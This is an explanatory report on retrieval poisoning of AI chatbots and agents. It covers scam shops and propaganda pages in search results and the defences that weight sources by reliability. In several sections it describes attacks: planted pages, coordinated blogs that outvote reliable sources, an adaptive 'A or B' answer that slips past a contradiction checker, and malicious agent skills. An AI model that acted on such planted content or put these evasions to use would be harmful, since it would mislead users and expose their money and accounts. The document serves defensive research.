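In November 2026, The Verge reported on Podqi's test of shopping advice from AI chatbots. Podqi sells related services, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. According to Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026), Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy them and what their regional websites were. Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* ("ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity send shoppers to fake shops", 2026) gives the number of answers as 6,795.

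Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers or revived defunct ones, and others sold counterfeit goods. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent made no comment and 9 per cent warned against it. If each assistant gave about a third of the answers, roughly one answer in 20 recommended a risky site.

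The pattern of failures suggests that a lack of competing pages played a large part. Small brands fared worst, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky shops. If a brand has no website for a particular country, only an impostor has a reason to claim it does. The assistants then misplaced their trust in the search results and recommended these shops. Landymore gives no figures for ordinary search, so the assistants may have done no worse than the search engines behind them, and the scammers may have built their sites for search engines without thinking about AI.

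A brand that closes down leaves a similar gap, because people still search for its name but its genuine site is no longer there to compete with copies. TechSpot's *PSA* reported in June 2026 that Ask Silver, a service that checks for scams, had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers. According to Landymore, the fake sites included clones of defunct brands' websites, designed to steal bank details.

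Scammers exploit the same weakness by publishing their own phone numbers as company helplines. An assistant that repeats such a number sends the caller to the scammer. This should work best when the company publishes no number of its own. An assistant could avoid many of these mistakes by taking contact details only from the company's official site, but it would have to identify that site correctly, which Podqi's results suggest is not always easy.

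### The dispute over the Pravda network

Propaganda is the most disputed case. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard said the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots (quoted in Meduza, 2025), a tactic others call "LLM grooming".

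In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagree about the cause. Their small audit found little evidence of grooming. Chatbots occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked websites, but the researchers attribute this to gaps in reliable coverage rather than manipulation.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. NewsGuard could be right about the network's intentions even if the network has little effect. NewsGuard's figure of 33 per cent applies to questions about false claims the network had spread, so it is weak evidence of how often people meet such claims in everyday use. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues was too small to show that the network never matters.

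A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, since someone may fill it on purpose. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web pick it up, and it treats data voids and deliberate seeding as causes that can operate together. The disagreement is about whether the number of pages matters. If the void explains the result, one page might have been enough, and the other 149 websites added little. Results from Liu and colleagues hint that volume has some effect. Twenty articles on one invented topic drew 128 citations, while a single article on another drew 24. That is about five times as many citations from twenty times as many articles, though the difference in topic makes the comparison inexact.

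"Grooming" also covers both false pages that enter a model's training data and false pages that reach it through search. A count of false answers doesn't always show which route was involved. The route affects how long the harm lasts, because a search company can drop a site from its index, but a claim learned in training may persist until the developer changes the model. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cautions that the most worrying "groomed" behaviours may not last as models and their safeguards improve. Both studies also tested chatbots that are now old.

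The evidence suggests that chatbots repeat Pravda's false claims mainly because few other pages cover the same subjects, though a chatbot must also wrongly treat the pages it finds as reliable. Neither side has shown that search rank had a separate effect. Researchers could test this by asking an agent the same question with different numbers of Pravda pages in its search index, both with and without reliable pages on the subject. If a few reliable pages removed the false answers however many Pravda pages were present, the critics would be right that a lack of competing pages was the main cause.

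## Methods that weigh retrieved documents by source reliability

When planted pages reach an agent's search results, the system around the agent can still limit their influence on the answer. One way is to give each document or publisher a reliability score and weight it by that score. Most published tests of this idea used small models from 2023 and 2024, so their percentages are out of date, but the formulas and the conditions under which they fail don't depend on the model's age.

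The simplest method changes the ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies the usual similarity score by the reliability of the source:

score(d) = sim(q, d) × reliability of d's source

Suppose a blog on water and digestion has a similarity of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.4, while a clinic's page has a similarity of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives the blog 0.36 and the clinic 0.68, so the clinic moves ahead. But this only reorders what the search found, so if every result comes from a poor source, a poor source still ranks first. Every method of this kind also either needs someone to supply the reliability scores or makes an assumption in their place.

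### Training a model to use credibility labels

A developer could write "high credibility" or "low credibility" above each document and let the model decide how much to rely on it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that existing models made poor use of such labels, so they trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to follow the labels. They call the method credibility-aware generation.

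Each of about 15,000 training examples contained a question, a set of labelled documents, and an explanation of the right answer that referred to the labels. GPT-3.5 was given the right answers before it wrote the explanations, so it only had to justify them. A retriever scored how well each document matched the question, and software sorted the scores into high, medium and low "credibility". The models therefore learned to rely on labels that measured relevance, not reliability.

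In the tests, the label could also reflect a document's age and source:

credibility = min( max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S )

R is the document's relevance and S is the reliability of its source, both scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the document's age when the user asks, and the brackets around T / threshold mean rounding down. For example, a news article might score 3 on both R and S but be five weeks old, on a subject where news goes stale after two weeks. Rounding 5/2 down gives 2, so the article's credibility falls to 1. The lowest factor determines the result, so a clinic's page that only loosely matches the question gets a low label however reliable the clinic is.

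The most relevant test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In its harshest version, language models had written three quarters of the articles to support a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Trained to use labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

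Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the fake articles had made the untrained models do worse than chance. Training helped a lot, but much of the gain was unrelated to credibility. A control version of Llama 2 7B, trained on the same material but without labels, scored between 33 and 37 per cent when tested without them (the paper's tables differ slightly). More than half of that model's improvement therefore came from practice at answering questions from documents.

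The source ratings in this test were also correct, because the researchers knew which articles were fake, but the best model still got 39 per cent of the questions wrong. To test the effect of better labels on general questions, Pan and colleagues marked the passages that supported the answer as high and all others as low. The average score of the trained 7B model rose from 46.6 to 61.0 per cent. These labels nearly give away the answer, so the gain is an upper limit, but it shows how much the method depends on whoever writes the labels.

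### Scaling down a model's attention

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, apply the score inside the model, with no retraining. As a language model writes each word, components called attention heads assign weights to the words that came before, and a word with more weight has more influence. CrAM first rescales the documents' credibility scores to run from 0 to 1:

s̄ᵢ = (sᵢ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

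It then multiplies the attention on each word by the rescaled score of the document that contains it, and adjusts the results so they again add up to 1. Words outside the documents, such as those in the user's question, have a multiplier of 1.

Suppose three documents have scores of 9, 8 and 7 out of 10. The formula rescales them to 1, 0.5 and 0. Leaving out attention to the question, an attention head that had split its attention among the documents 50, 30 and 20 per cent would now split it 77, 23 and 0 per cent. The third document gets no attention despite its fairly high score, because the formula compares documents only with one another. For the same reason, if all three had low scores, the highest-scoring one would still keep its full weight.

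Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and CrAM changes only some of them. To choose, the researchers gave the model questions with one false document that supported a wrong answer. They set that document's score to 0 in a single head and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell:

effect of head h = P(wrong answer) − P(wrong answer with head h changed)

They averaged this over 100 questions and picked the heads with the largest effects. The choice matters because changing every head cut Llama 3's accuracy on one set of questions from 36.9 to 22.4 per cent.

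The main test mixed four Wikipedia passages with one false article that GPT-3.5 wrote. The researchers tried CrAM with ideal scores (10 for every genuine passage and 1 for every false one) and with scores from GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly on two collections of factual questions.

| Documents and defence | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
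| Four genuine passages | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| One false article added, no defence | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| Low-scoring documents removed, GPT-3.5 scores | 26.6 | 57.7 |
| CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | 30.7 | 62.2 |
| CrAM, ideal scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |

CrAM recovered most of the lost accuracy, but so did simply removing documents with low scores. On Natural Questions, using CrAM instead of removing documents added 4.1 points with the same GPT-3.5 scores, while better scores added 6.2. With ideal scores, the model did better than it had with no false articles. Deng and colleagues suspect that some false articles revealed the right answer by denying it, such as one claiming that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein and not to Röntgen.

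CrAM requires changing the model's internal workings, so a developer who accesses a commercial model through an API cannot use it. The test also made credibility easy for GPT-3.5 to rate, because the false articles supported wrong answers but were not written to earn high credibility scores.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

A publisher's reputation could supply the scores, but many sources have no reputation to speak of. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources. Their system asks the model the same question once per source, using only that source's documents. It replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know" and groups answers that mean the same thing. The sources then vote, and the winner is the answer *u* with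 the largest total

Σ vᵢ, over the sources *i* that gave answer *u*,

where vᵢ is the weight of source *i*. The system sets the weights in advance with a batch of practice questions:

1. Give each of the N sources a weight of 1.
2. Find the winning answer to every practice question by weighted vote.
3. For each source, compute ŵᵢ, the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
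4. Set vᵢ = Nŵᵢ − 1 and return to step 2, until the weights settle.

The paper's example is the question of when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Two of six sources answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and three gave no date. A simple majority vote picks 2018, but the correct answer is 2017. The two sources that answered 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the one that answered 2017 had 0.89. With N at 6, 2018 gets a score of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 and 2017 gets 4.34.

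To reduce computation, the system consults only the four most reliable sources with information relevant to the question. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model processed by 99 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues also tested their estimates on three real sources, two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. GPT-4o-mini checked each source's claims against the top 20 Google News results. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from human fact-checking. The result is good, but politicians suit the method because their claims attract a lot of coverage, including published fact-checks that the search may well have returned. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects, where there is less to compare against.

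Agreement among sources can be a useful guide even when most of them are bad. In a simulation with nine sources, seven of them right only 10 per cent of the time, the system answered 55.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 31.2 per cent for a simple majority vote. Bad sources that contradict one another split the vote, so a few good ones can win and gain weight. Each source in this simulation also had relevant documents for only 60 per cent of questions, so the bad sources didn't outnumber the good ones in every vote. People who plant pages can make them all give the same answer, which would prevent the vote from splitting.

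*CrEst* (2025) applies the same principle to individual documents. It measures how similar the documents in the context are and treats agreement as a sign of credibility, so nobody has to label their credibility by hand. It seems to have the same weakness, but more severely, because it compares only the documents in the context.

### A vote among five documents

Suppose a user asks whether drinking water with meals harms digestion, and the search returns five documents from five sources. A clinic and a nutrition society say no. Three blogs say yes because their owners have agreed on a story to sell supplements. The table applies the formula vᵢ = 5ŵᵢ − 1 with different reliabilities.

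| Reliability used | Clinic and society (no) | Three blogs (yes) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one vote each | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Yes |
| 0.9 for the reliable pair, 0.3 for the blogs | 2 × 3.5 = 7 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | No |
| 0.9 for the reliable pair, 0.7 for the blogs | 2 × 3.5 = 7 | 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 | Yes |
| Estimated from agreement | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Yes |

With good weights, the correct answer wins by a wide margin, but it can lose even when the weights are not wildly wrong. In the third row, each blog still has a clearly lower score than the clinic, but the three blogs together outweigh it.

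The last row assumes that the blogs answer 80 per cent of the practice questions honestly and repeat their shared story on the rest. In the first round, all sources have equal weight, so the blogs outvote the clinic and the society on every question where the groups differ. The blogs therefore match the winning answer every time and get a reliability of 1.0, while the clinic and the society match it 80 per cent of the time. Further rounds don't change this result, so the clinic and the society end up with lower weights because they answered correctly where the blogs did not.

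Using each source's true average accuracy wouldn't help here either. If the clinic and the society are always right and the blogs are right 80 per cent of the time, the clinic and the society should each get a weight of 4 and each blog a weight of 3, and the blogs still win by 9 to 8. An overall score doesn't show that the blogs are unreliable on this subject. Wilson's point that authority is limited to particular subjects applies to weights as well as to people.

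Weights that work with three blogs can also fail when more blogs are added. With nine blogs at 0.3, N is 11, and the blogs total 20.7 against 17.8 for the reliable pair. Letting only the four most reliable sources vote prevents this, because at most two of them can be blogs. However, this rule depends on ranking the sources correctly, and in the last row of the table the blogs would take three of the four places.

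### Answering from one passage at a time

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits the influence of any single passage without using scores. RobustRAG normally has the model answer from each passage separately, so a false passage can't affect how the model reads the others. It then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, one method counts votes from the retrieved passages. An attacker who plants *k′* passages among the top *k* displaces the *k′* lowest-ranked genuine ones and adds up to *k′* votes for a chosen answer. If one answer leads by more than *k′* votes among the remaining genuine passages, the attacker cannot change the outcome. For example, if one of ten passages is planted, a six-to-three lead among the nine genuine passages is safe, but the planted passage could turn a five-to-four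 lead into a tie.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" look different to a computer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that occur at least

μ = min(αn, β)

times, where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then writes its final answer from the surviving keywords alone. A second version combines the model's predictions for each next word across the passages.

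For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, μ is 2, and one planted passage can't get a new keyword accepted by itself. If only five do, μ is 1 and every keyword is accepted, including the attacker's. The protection is weakest when few pages address the question, which is also when planted pages are most effective on the live web.

On 100 news questions, Mistral 7B with the keyword method was right 71 per cent of the time without an attack. For 38 per cent of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker put in one of the ten passages. That share fell to zero once half the passages were corrupt. When the researchers planted a false passage, the model gave the attacker's answer to 15 per cent of the questions, compared with 80 per cent without the keyword method.

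The proof is valuable because it holds even against an attacker who knows every detail of the system. However, it concerns how many passages are corrupted, not which ones deserve belief. RobustRAG gives every passage the same influence, which amounts to assuming that most of them are honest, so it does not favor the clinic in the example with the three blogs. Hwang and colleagues found that when sources differed in reliability, RobustRAG did worse than a simple majority vote among the sources.

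### Treating search rank as reliability

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares three authors with RobustRAG, does use reliability scores. Its system accepts either explicit scores or the order of the search results. When it has only the order, it treats the first result as the most reliable.

The basic version answers the question from each document separately, as RobustRAG does. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradiction. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another and gives only that group to the main model. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. If the contradiction checker never made a mistake and fewer than half the documents were false, this method would keep every accurate document and remove every false one. In simulations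 with an imperfect checker, it remained effective until about three of ten documents were false.

Ranking the clinic and the society first and second would not help the clinic here, because the three blogs agree with one another and so still form the largest group.

For longer lists, the system relies on rank much more heavily. It draws 20 random samples of two documents each, answers from each sample, and then looks for the largest consistent group of answers. The chance of drawing the document at rank *i* is proportional to

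0.9^(i − 1)

With 50 documents, each draw is about 175 times as likely to pick the first as the last, and 65 per cent of draws come from the top ten. The table shows the percentage of 500 TriviaQA questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly when one of the 50 documents made a false claim.

| Defence | False document at rank 1 | At rank 25 | At rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
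| RobustRAG | 62.6 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| ReliabilityRAG with sampling | 59.6 | 75.4 | 74.6 |

ReliabilityRAG easily outperforms RobustRAG when the false document ranks low, but scores three points lower when that document ranks first. Shen and colleagues accept this weakness as unavoidable in a method that gives top results more weight. They defend the tradeoff by arguing that search companies have spent over two decades fighting manipulation, so the top position is the hardest for an attacker to reach.

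That argument is reasonable for a popular query on a major search engine, but not for a data void. It also depends on the agent receiving results in an order that reflects how the engine rates their quality, which wasn't the case in the paper's own experiments. The researchers collected snippets from Google, found that many were cut short, and reordered them with a program that scores relevance. The "reliability" signal in these tests therefore measured relevance, and a false page written to match the question closely would probably have scored well.

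The researchers also chose the rank at which the false document appeared. Their results therefore show how much the method helps if false pages rank low, but not whether false pages actually rank low. In the earlier paper, Xiang and colleagues chose not to treat ranking as reliable because attackers can manipulate it. If a system has nothing better than rank to use, weights that decline more gradually would be easier to justify. Shen and colleagues tried a more gradual decline and found slightly better protection when the false document was at rank 1 and slightly worse protection when it was lower.

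### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. RobustRAG's proof covers such attackers within its limits. Shen and colleagues tested one adaptive attack on their own system, using Mistral 7B. The system's contradiction checker rarely detects a conflict between "A" and "A or B", so the attack made the model answer "A or B", where B was false. When the false document ranked first, this attack got it into the final group for 72.4 per cent of questions, compared with 61.4 per cent for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, apparently because the hedged answer pushed the model less strongly towards B. A single attack devised by the system's own designers is weak evidence that the system would withstand a more determined attacker.

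The contradiction test also works better for questions with one correct answer than for questions with several. Two different dates for the same event conflict, so the checker can separate them. But suppose a user asks for good digestive supplements, and a planted page recommends an invented brand while honest pages recommend real ones. Several brands can be good, so the answers may not contradict one another, and the invented brand could pass the test. Promotions of this kind made up much of the evidence on planted pages in 2026.

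An attacker can also manipulate the reliability scores, and the tactic depends on how the scores are produced. If a model rates the text, as GPT-3.5 did for CrAM, an attacker can write false pages in the style of a medical journal. If the score is based on agreement between pages, the attacker can publish several that make the same claim, and if it is based on rank, the attacker can use search optimization. Scores based on web addresses improved answers in the filtering test by Yao and colleagues, but an attacker can exploit them by posting on respected sites that let anyone publish.

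Even an accurate reliability score can go out of date. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a reliable account that someone hacks and uses to spread false claims. Their system estimates reliability in advance, so the hacked account would keep its high weight until the next update.

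## Designs that separate indexing from trust decisions

Weighting documents by reliability leaves open who sets the weights and who corrects them after someone hacks a reliable account. One answer is to have an index record what exists and what matches a query, while a separate component makes the trust decision by choosing how much weight a source gets for a given claim or action. That component uses its own inputs instead of just reusing the search score, and its owner is responsible for its mistakes.

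A single ranking like Bing's doesn't show why a page ranks where it does. If the trust decision is a separate field, the agent can see that a blog fits the query perfectly but that nobody has checked it. A publisher who objects to the decision also knows whom to ask for a correction. The decision can still be wrong, but the error is easier to find.

### Trust spread from hand-checked sites

Web search had a version of this idea two decades ago. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, wanted to help search companies find spam, meaning pages built to mislead search engines. People can usually recognise spam, but they can't inspect billions of pages. TrustRank has them inspect a few and extends their judgement along links, on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It works as follows:

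1. Pick candidates from which many other pages can be reached, by running PageRank with every link reversed.
2. Have a person mark each candidate as good or spam.
3. Divide the starting trust equally among the good ones, called seeds, and give every other page none.
4. Pass trust along links until the scores settle.

The score of a page *p* is

T(p) = 0.85 × Σ T(q)/C(q) + 0.15 × d(p),

where the sum runs over the pages *q* that link to *p*, C(q) is the number of links going out of *q*, and d(p) is the page's share of the starting trust. PageRank gives every page the same starting share, so this last term is the only difference.

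The paper gives an example web of four good pages and three bad ones, with two of the good pages as seeds. The seeds score 0.18 and 0.15, and the other good pages score 0.12 and 0. The bad pages score 0.13, 0.05 and 0.05. The good page with a score of 0 has no pages linking to it. The bad page at 0.13 scores higher than the good page at 0.12 because a seed links to it.

A link made to correct an error can cause the same problem. In the earlier three-page web, the clinic links to the nutrition society and to the blog whose error it is correcting. If the clinic is the only seed, it scores 0.49, the blog 0.30 and the society 0.21. The blog outranks the society even though the seed was checked by hand, because the formula still treats a link to an error as a recommendation.

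Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. One of them inspected 1,250 candidates and kept 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable institution such as a government body, a university or a company. They then grouped the sites by score and drew a sample, of which 748 sites were usable. Almost 20 per cent of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, compared with virtually none in the top five TrustRank groups. The same person chose the seeds and judged the sample, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased the results.

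More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank couldn't separate the good ones from the bad. It was also designed only to detect spam, meaning attempts to fool a search engine, so a sincere blogger's site would count as good even if it was wrong about digestion. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up, added subject matter to the calculation.

Gyöngyi and colleagues suggested using the scores either to filter the index or to adjust the ranking. Adjusting the ranking no longer keeps indexing separate from trust decisions, because the agent again receives one list that mixes the different reasons for a page's position.

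### Trust earned by accurate facts

A team at Google tried to do without links altogether. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, defined a source's accuracy as the chance that a value it gives for a fact is correct. Their software extracted facts from web pages as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Nobody could say in advance which sources were accurate or which facts were true, so the program estimated each from the other:

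1. Give every source a starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Work out how probable each value is, given the sources that support it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it gives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If a source has accuracy A and there are *n* possible false values, the model assumes that the source gives the true value with probability A and each false one with probability (1 − A)/n. Each source that supports a value therefore multiplies its odds against any rival by

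nA / (1 − A).

With A at 0.8 and *n* at 10, each page multiplies the odds of the value it gives by 40. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, so the odds favour the true value by 40², or 1,600, to 1. But the calculation treats the pages as independent, so if five more sites copied the error, the odds would favour Kenyan by 64,000 to 1. Dong and colleagues regarded detecting copying among billions of sources as an open problem.

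The extraction software made mistakes far more often than the sites did, so the model also estimated the reliability of each extraction program to avoid counting extraction errors against the sites.

The program ranked true facts above false ones more reliably when the researchers set the starting accuracies by checking facts against Freebase, a large public database. Its score on a standard measure of this ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key, so the gain may be overstated.

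The program extracted facts from more than two billion pages and scored 119 million of them. The researchers inspected 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. These results are good evidence that a trust score can provide information that a measure of popularity doesn't.

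A site can also earn a high score with trivial facts. Twelve of the 100 inspected sites had too few non-trivial facts, such as a site about Hindi films that mostly gives the films' language as Hindi. Someone promoting a digestive supplement could publish thousands of correct birth dates next to one false health claim. Many health claims don't fit into a triple anyway.

### Public logs and browsers' trust lists

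Web security separates indexing from trust decisions more fully, and this has worked at scale for years. A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular web domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts one only if its issuer is on the browser's list of trusted issuers. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar created false certificates for Google's domains, and outsiders had no complete record of what DigiNotar had issued.

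Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response. The issuer sends each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate. The browser checks for these timestamps, which Chrome has required for new certificates since 2018. Domain owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that nobody requested.

A log's operator must not be able to delete an embarrassing entry undetected, so the log computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains. Any change to an old entry changes the final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

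Certificate Transparency logs accept fraudulent certificates as well as genuine ones, because they exist to expose fraud. Browser makers decide which issuers to trust, and they can use the logs as evidence. In 2015, the logs revealed that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission, and browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

Agents could use a similar record of who published what and when, but it would settle fewer disputes. Google knows which certificates it requested, but nobody can settle a claim about stomach acid as conclusively. A valid certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest, since a scam shop can get one for its own domain.

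### What a registry listing shows

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools through programs called servers. In September 2025, the project launched a registry of public servers, "an open catalog" (Model Context Protocol, 2025) that developers and their agents can use to find servers to install.

A listing in the Model Context Protocol registry mainly shows who controls the server's name. According to the protocol's documentation, publishers must use a GitHub account or a web domain to prove that they own their namespace, the part of the name that identifies them. The registry leaves security scanning of the code to others. Its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but under the registry's moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

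The Model Context Protocol project deserves credit for plainly stating the principle that indexing and trust decisions should be separate. A working group is responsible for the protocol's ownership checks and moderation tools, which cover identity, but there may be no one responsible for deciding whether a listing is safe. The registry relies on package stores, which host the code, and on other catalogues that may add reviews or ratings. An agent that installs straight from the registry could skip the safety decision without anyone noticing. An attacker who registers a lookalike domain can also pass the ownership check, since the attacker owns that domain.

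Stores for agent skills carry a further risk, because a skill often contains instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. In early 2026, security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the public store for OpenClaw. A listing there showed only that a skill existed, and a high download count suggested at most that it was popular.

The Open Web Index applies the same division to web search. A European consortium of research institutions and computing centres, with EU funding, crawls the web and shares the index so that others can build search engines on it. One developer might build a medical search engine that includes only publishers it has checked, and another might include almost every publisher. Crawling is expensive, so a shared index should make it cheaper for developers to build search engines with different trust rules. Those developers could still merge trust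 and relevance into one ranking.

### Signed origins and approved publishers

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for files to carry a signed record of who or what created them and how they were edited. Software checks that a file hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list.

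The record shows where a page came from, not whether it is true. A supplement seller can sign a false claim about digestion, and the signature will be valid. The record would still help against forged institutional pages because the agent could check whether the institution had signed them. Such pages misled several models in the SearchGEO experiment. A missing signature is weak evidence as long as most honest publishers don't sign their pages and many websites strip the records from files.

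An allowlist, such as the domain lists that OpenAI and Anthropic offer developers, goes further and keeps unapproved publishers out of the results. It is easy to enforce, but a list that includes a respected forum also allows posts from anyone who uses it.

Some developers instead select sources when they build the index. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describes healthcare configurations, released on 24 November 2026, that can search a dedicated medical index. If experts choose the documents in such an index for reliability, an agent has good reason to give weight to a document's inclusion. The agent needs information about who chose the documents and by what standard, and it shouldn't give the same weight to a document's presence on the open web.

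### What developers' written rules cover

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool outputs, including search results, and quoted or untrusted text have "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to that content.

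"Authority" here is what Wilson called administrative authority, so the ranking guards against prompt injection but not against false claims.

Reliability comes up elsewhere in the document, mostly where a mistake could lead to a harmful action. The model should consider whether it can trust a tool and the site or service it reaches through that tool. In one example, a user asks about a tax credit, and a web page suggests entering a social security number at a link to check eligibility. The model should keep searching and direct the user to the official tax agency. In another, a user tells the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki that an attacker has altered. The user has delegated authority to the page, but the model should still question an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication.

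OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the 29 October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new version lists third-party manipulation as a main source of risk. It also lowers the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override.

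Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than as orders. It also says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of low-quality websites, and that Claude should match its trust in a channel to how easily someone could tamper with it. This last rule is useful for search because almost anyone can add a page to the web.

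Both documents leave most judgements about sources to the model. Models base these judgements on crude cues such as famous names, so a general instruction to be sceptical may change little. Written rules also do not guarantee behaviour, and OpenAI stated in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A separate trust component would give the model more specific information about sources and could overrule it on risky actions.

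### A policy for installing software

alokrm's *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, a practical guide from October 2026, recommends letting documents supply data while application code decides whether to permit each action. If a web page leads the model to attempt a forbidden action, the attempt should still fail. The policy below applies that rule to a case where a user asks an agent to find and install a skill that books flights. It is a worked example that nobody has tested.

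The index passes on the skill's name and exact version, a hash of its code, the publisher's namespace and how the registry verified it, the permissions the skill requests, and the publisher's description, labelled as the publisher's claim. It doesn't pass on the search rank or the download count. The agent may use rank to choose which skills to look up first, but not to decide which to install.

The trust component adds who reviewed that version, when, what they checked, and a verdict of approved, rejected or unknown. The application supplies the user's identity and what the task permits, and locks both before the agent reads any web pages.

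How much evidence the agent needs depends on what could go wrong. If *p* is the chance that the skill is safe, B the benefit of a safe skill and H the harm from a malicious one, installing is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

p > H / (B + H).

Suppose a skill saves the user $20 of effort. If it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the user's files or accounts, a malicious version might waste $5 of time. The skill is then worth using if the probability that it is safe exceeds 5/25, or 20 per cent. If the skill can spend money and a malicious version might steal $2,000, the threshold rises to 2,000/2,020, or 99 per cent. In a store where 98 per cent of skills are safe, a listing alone is enough evidence to run a skill in the sandbox, but not to let it spend money.

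| What the agent does | Evidence required | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the skill | A listing | Leave it out, or give the source of the claim |
| Recommends it | Verified publisher and one assessment independent of the publisher | Describe it as unverified |
| Installs it in a sandbox | Verified publisher, matching hash and malware scan | Don't install, and name the missing check |
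| Installs it with access to email, files or money | All of the above, an approved review of that version, and the user's consent to its permissions | Don't install, and offer a reviewed alternative or a sandbox |

The user's consent covers one installation and doesn't replace later checks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises requiring human approval for every payment, credential use, data export, access change and destructive operation. The skill would therefore need the user's approval again before buying a ticket.

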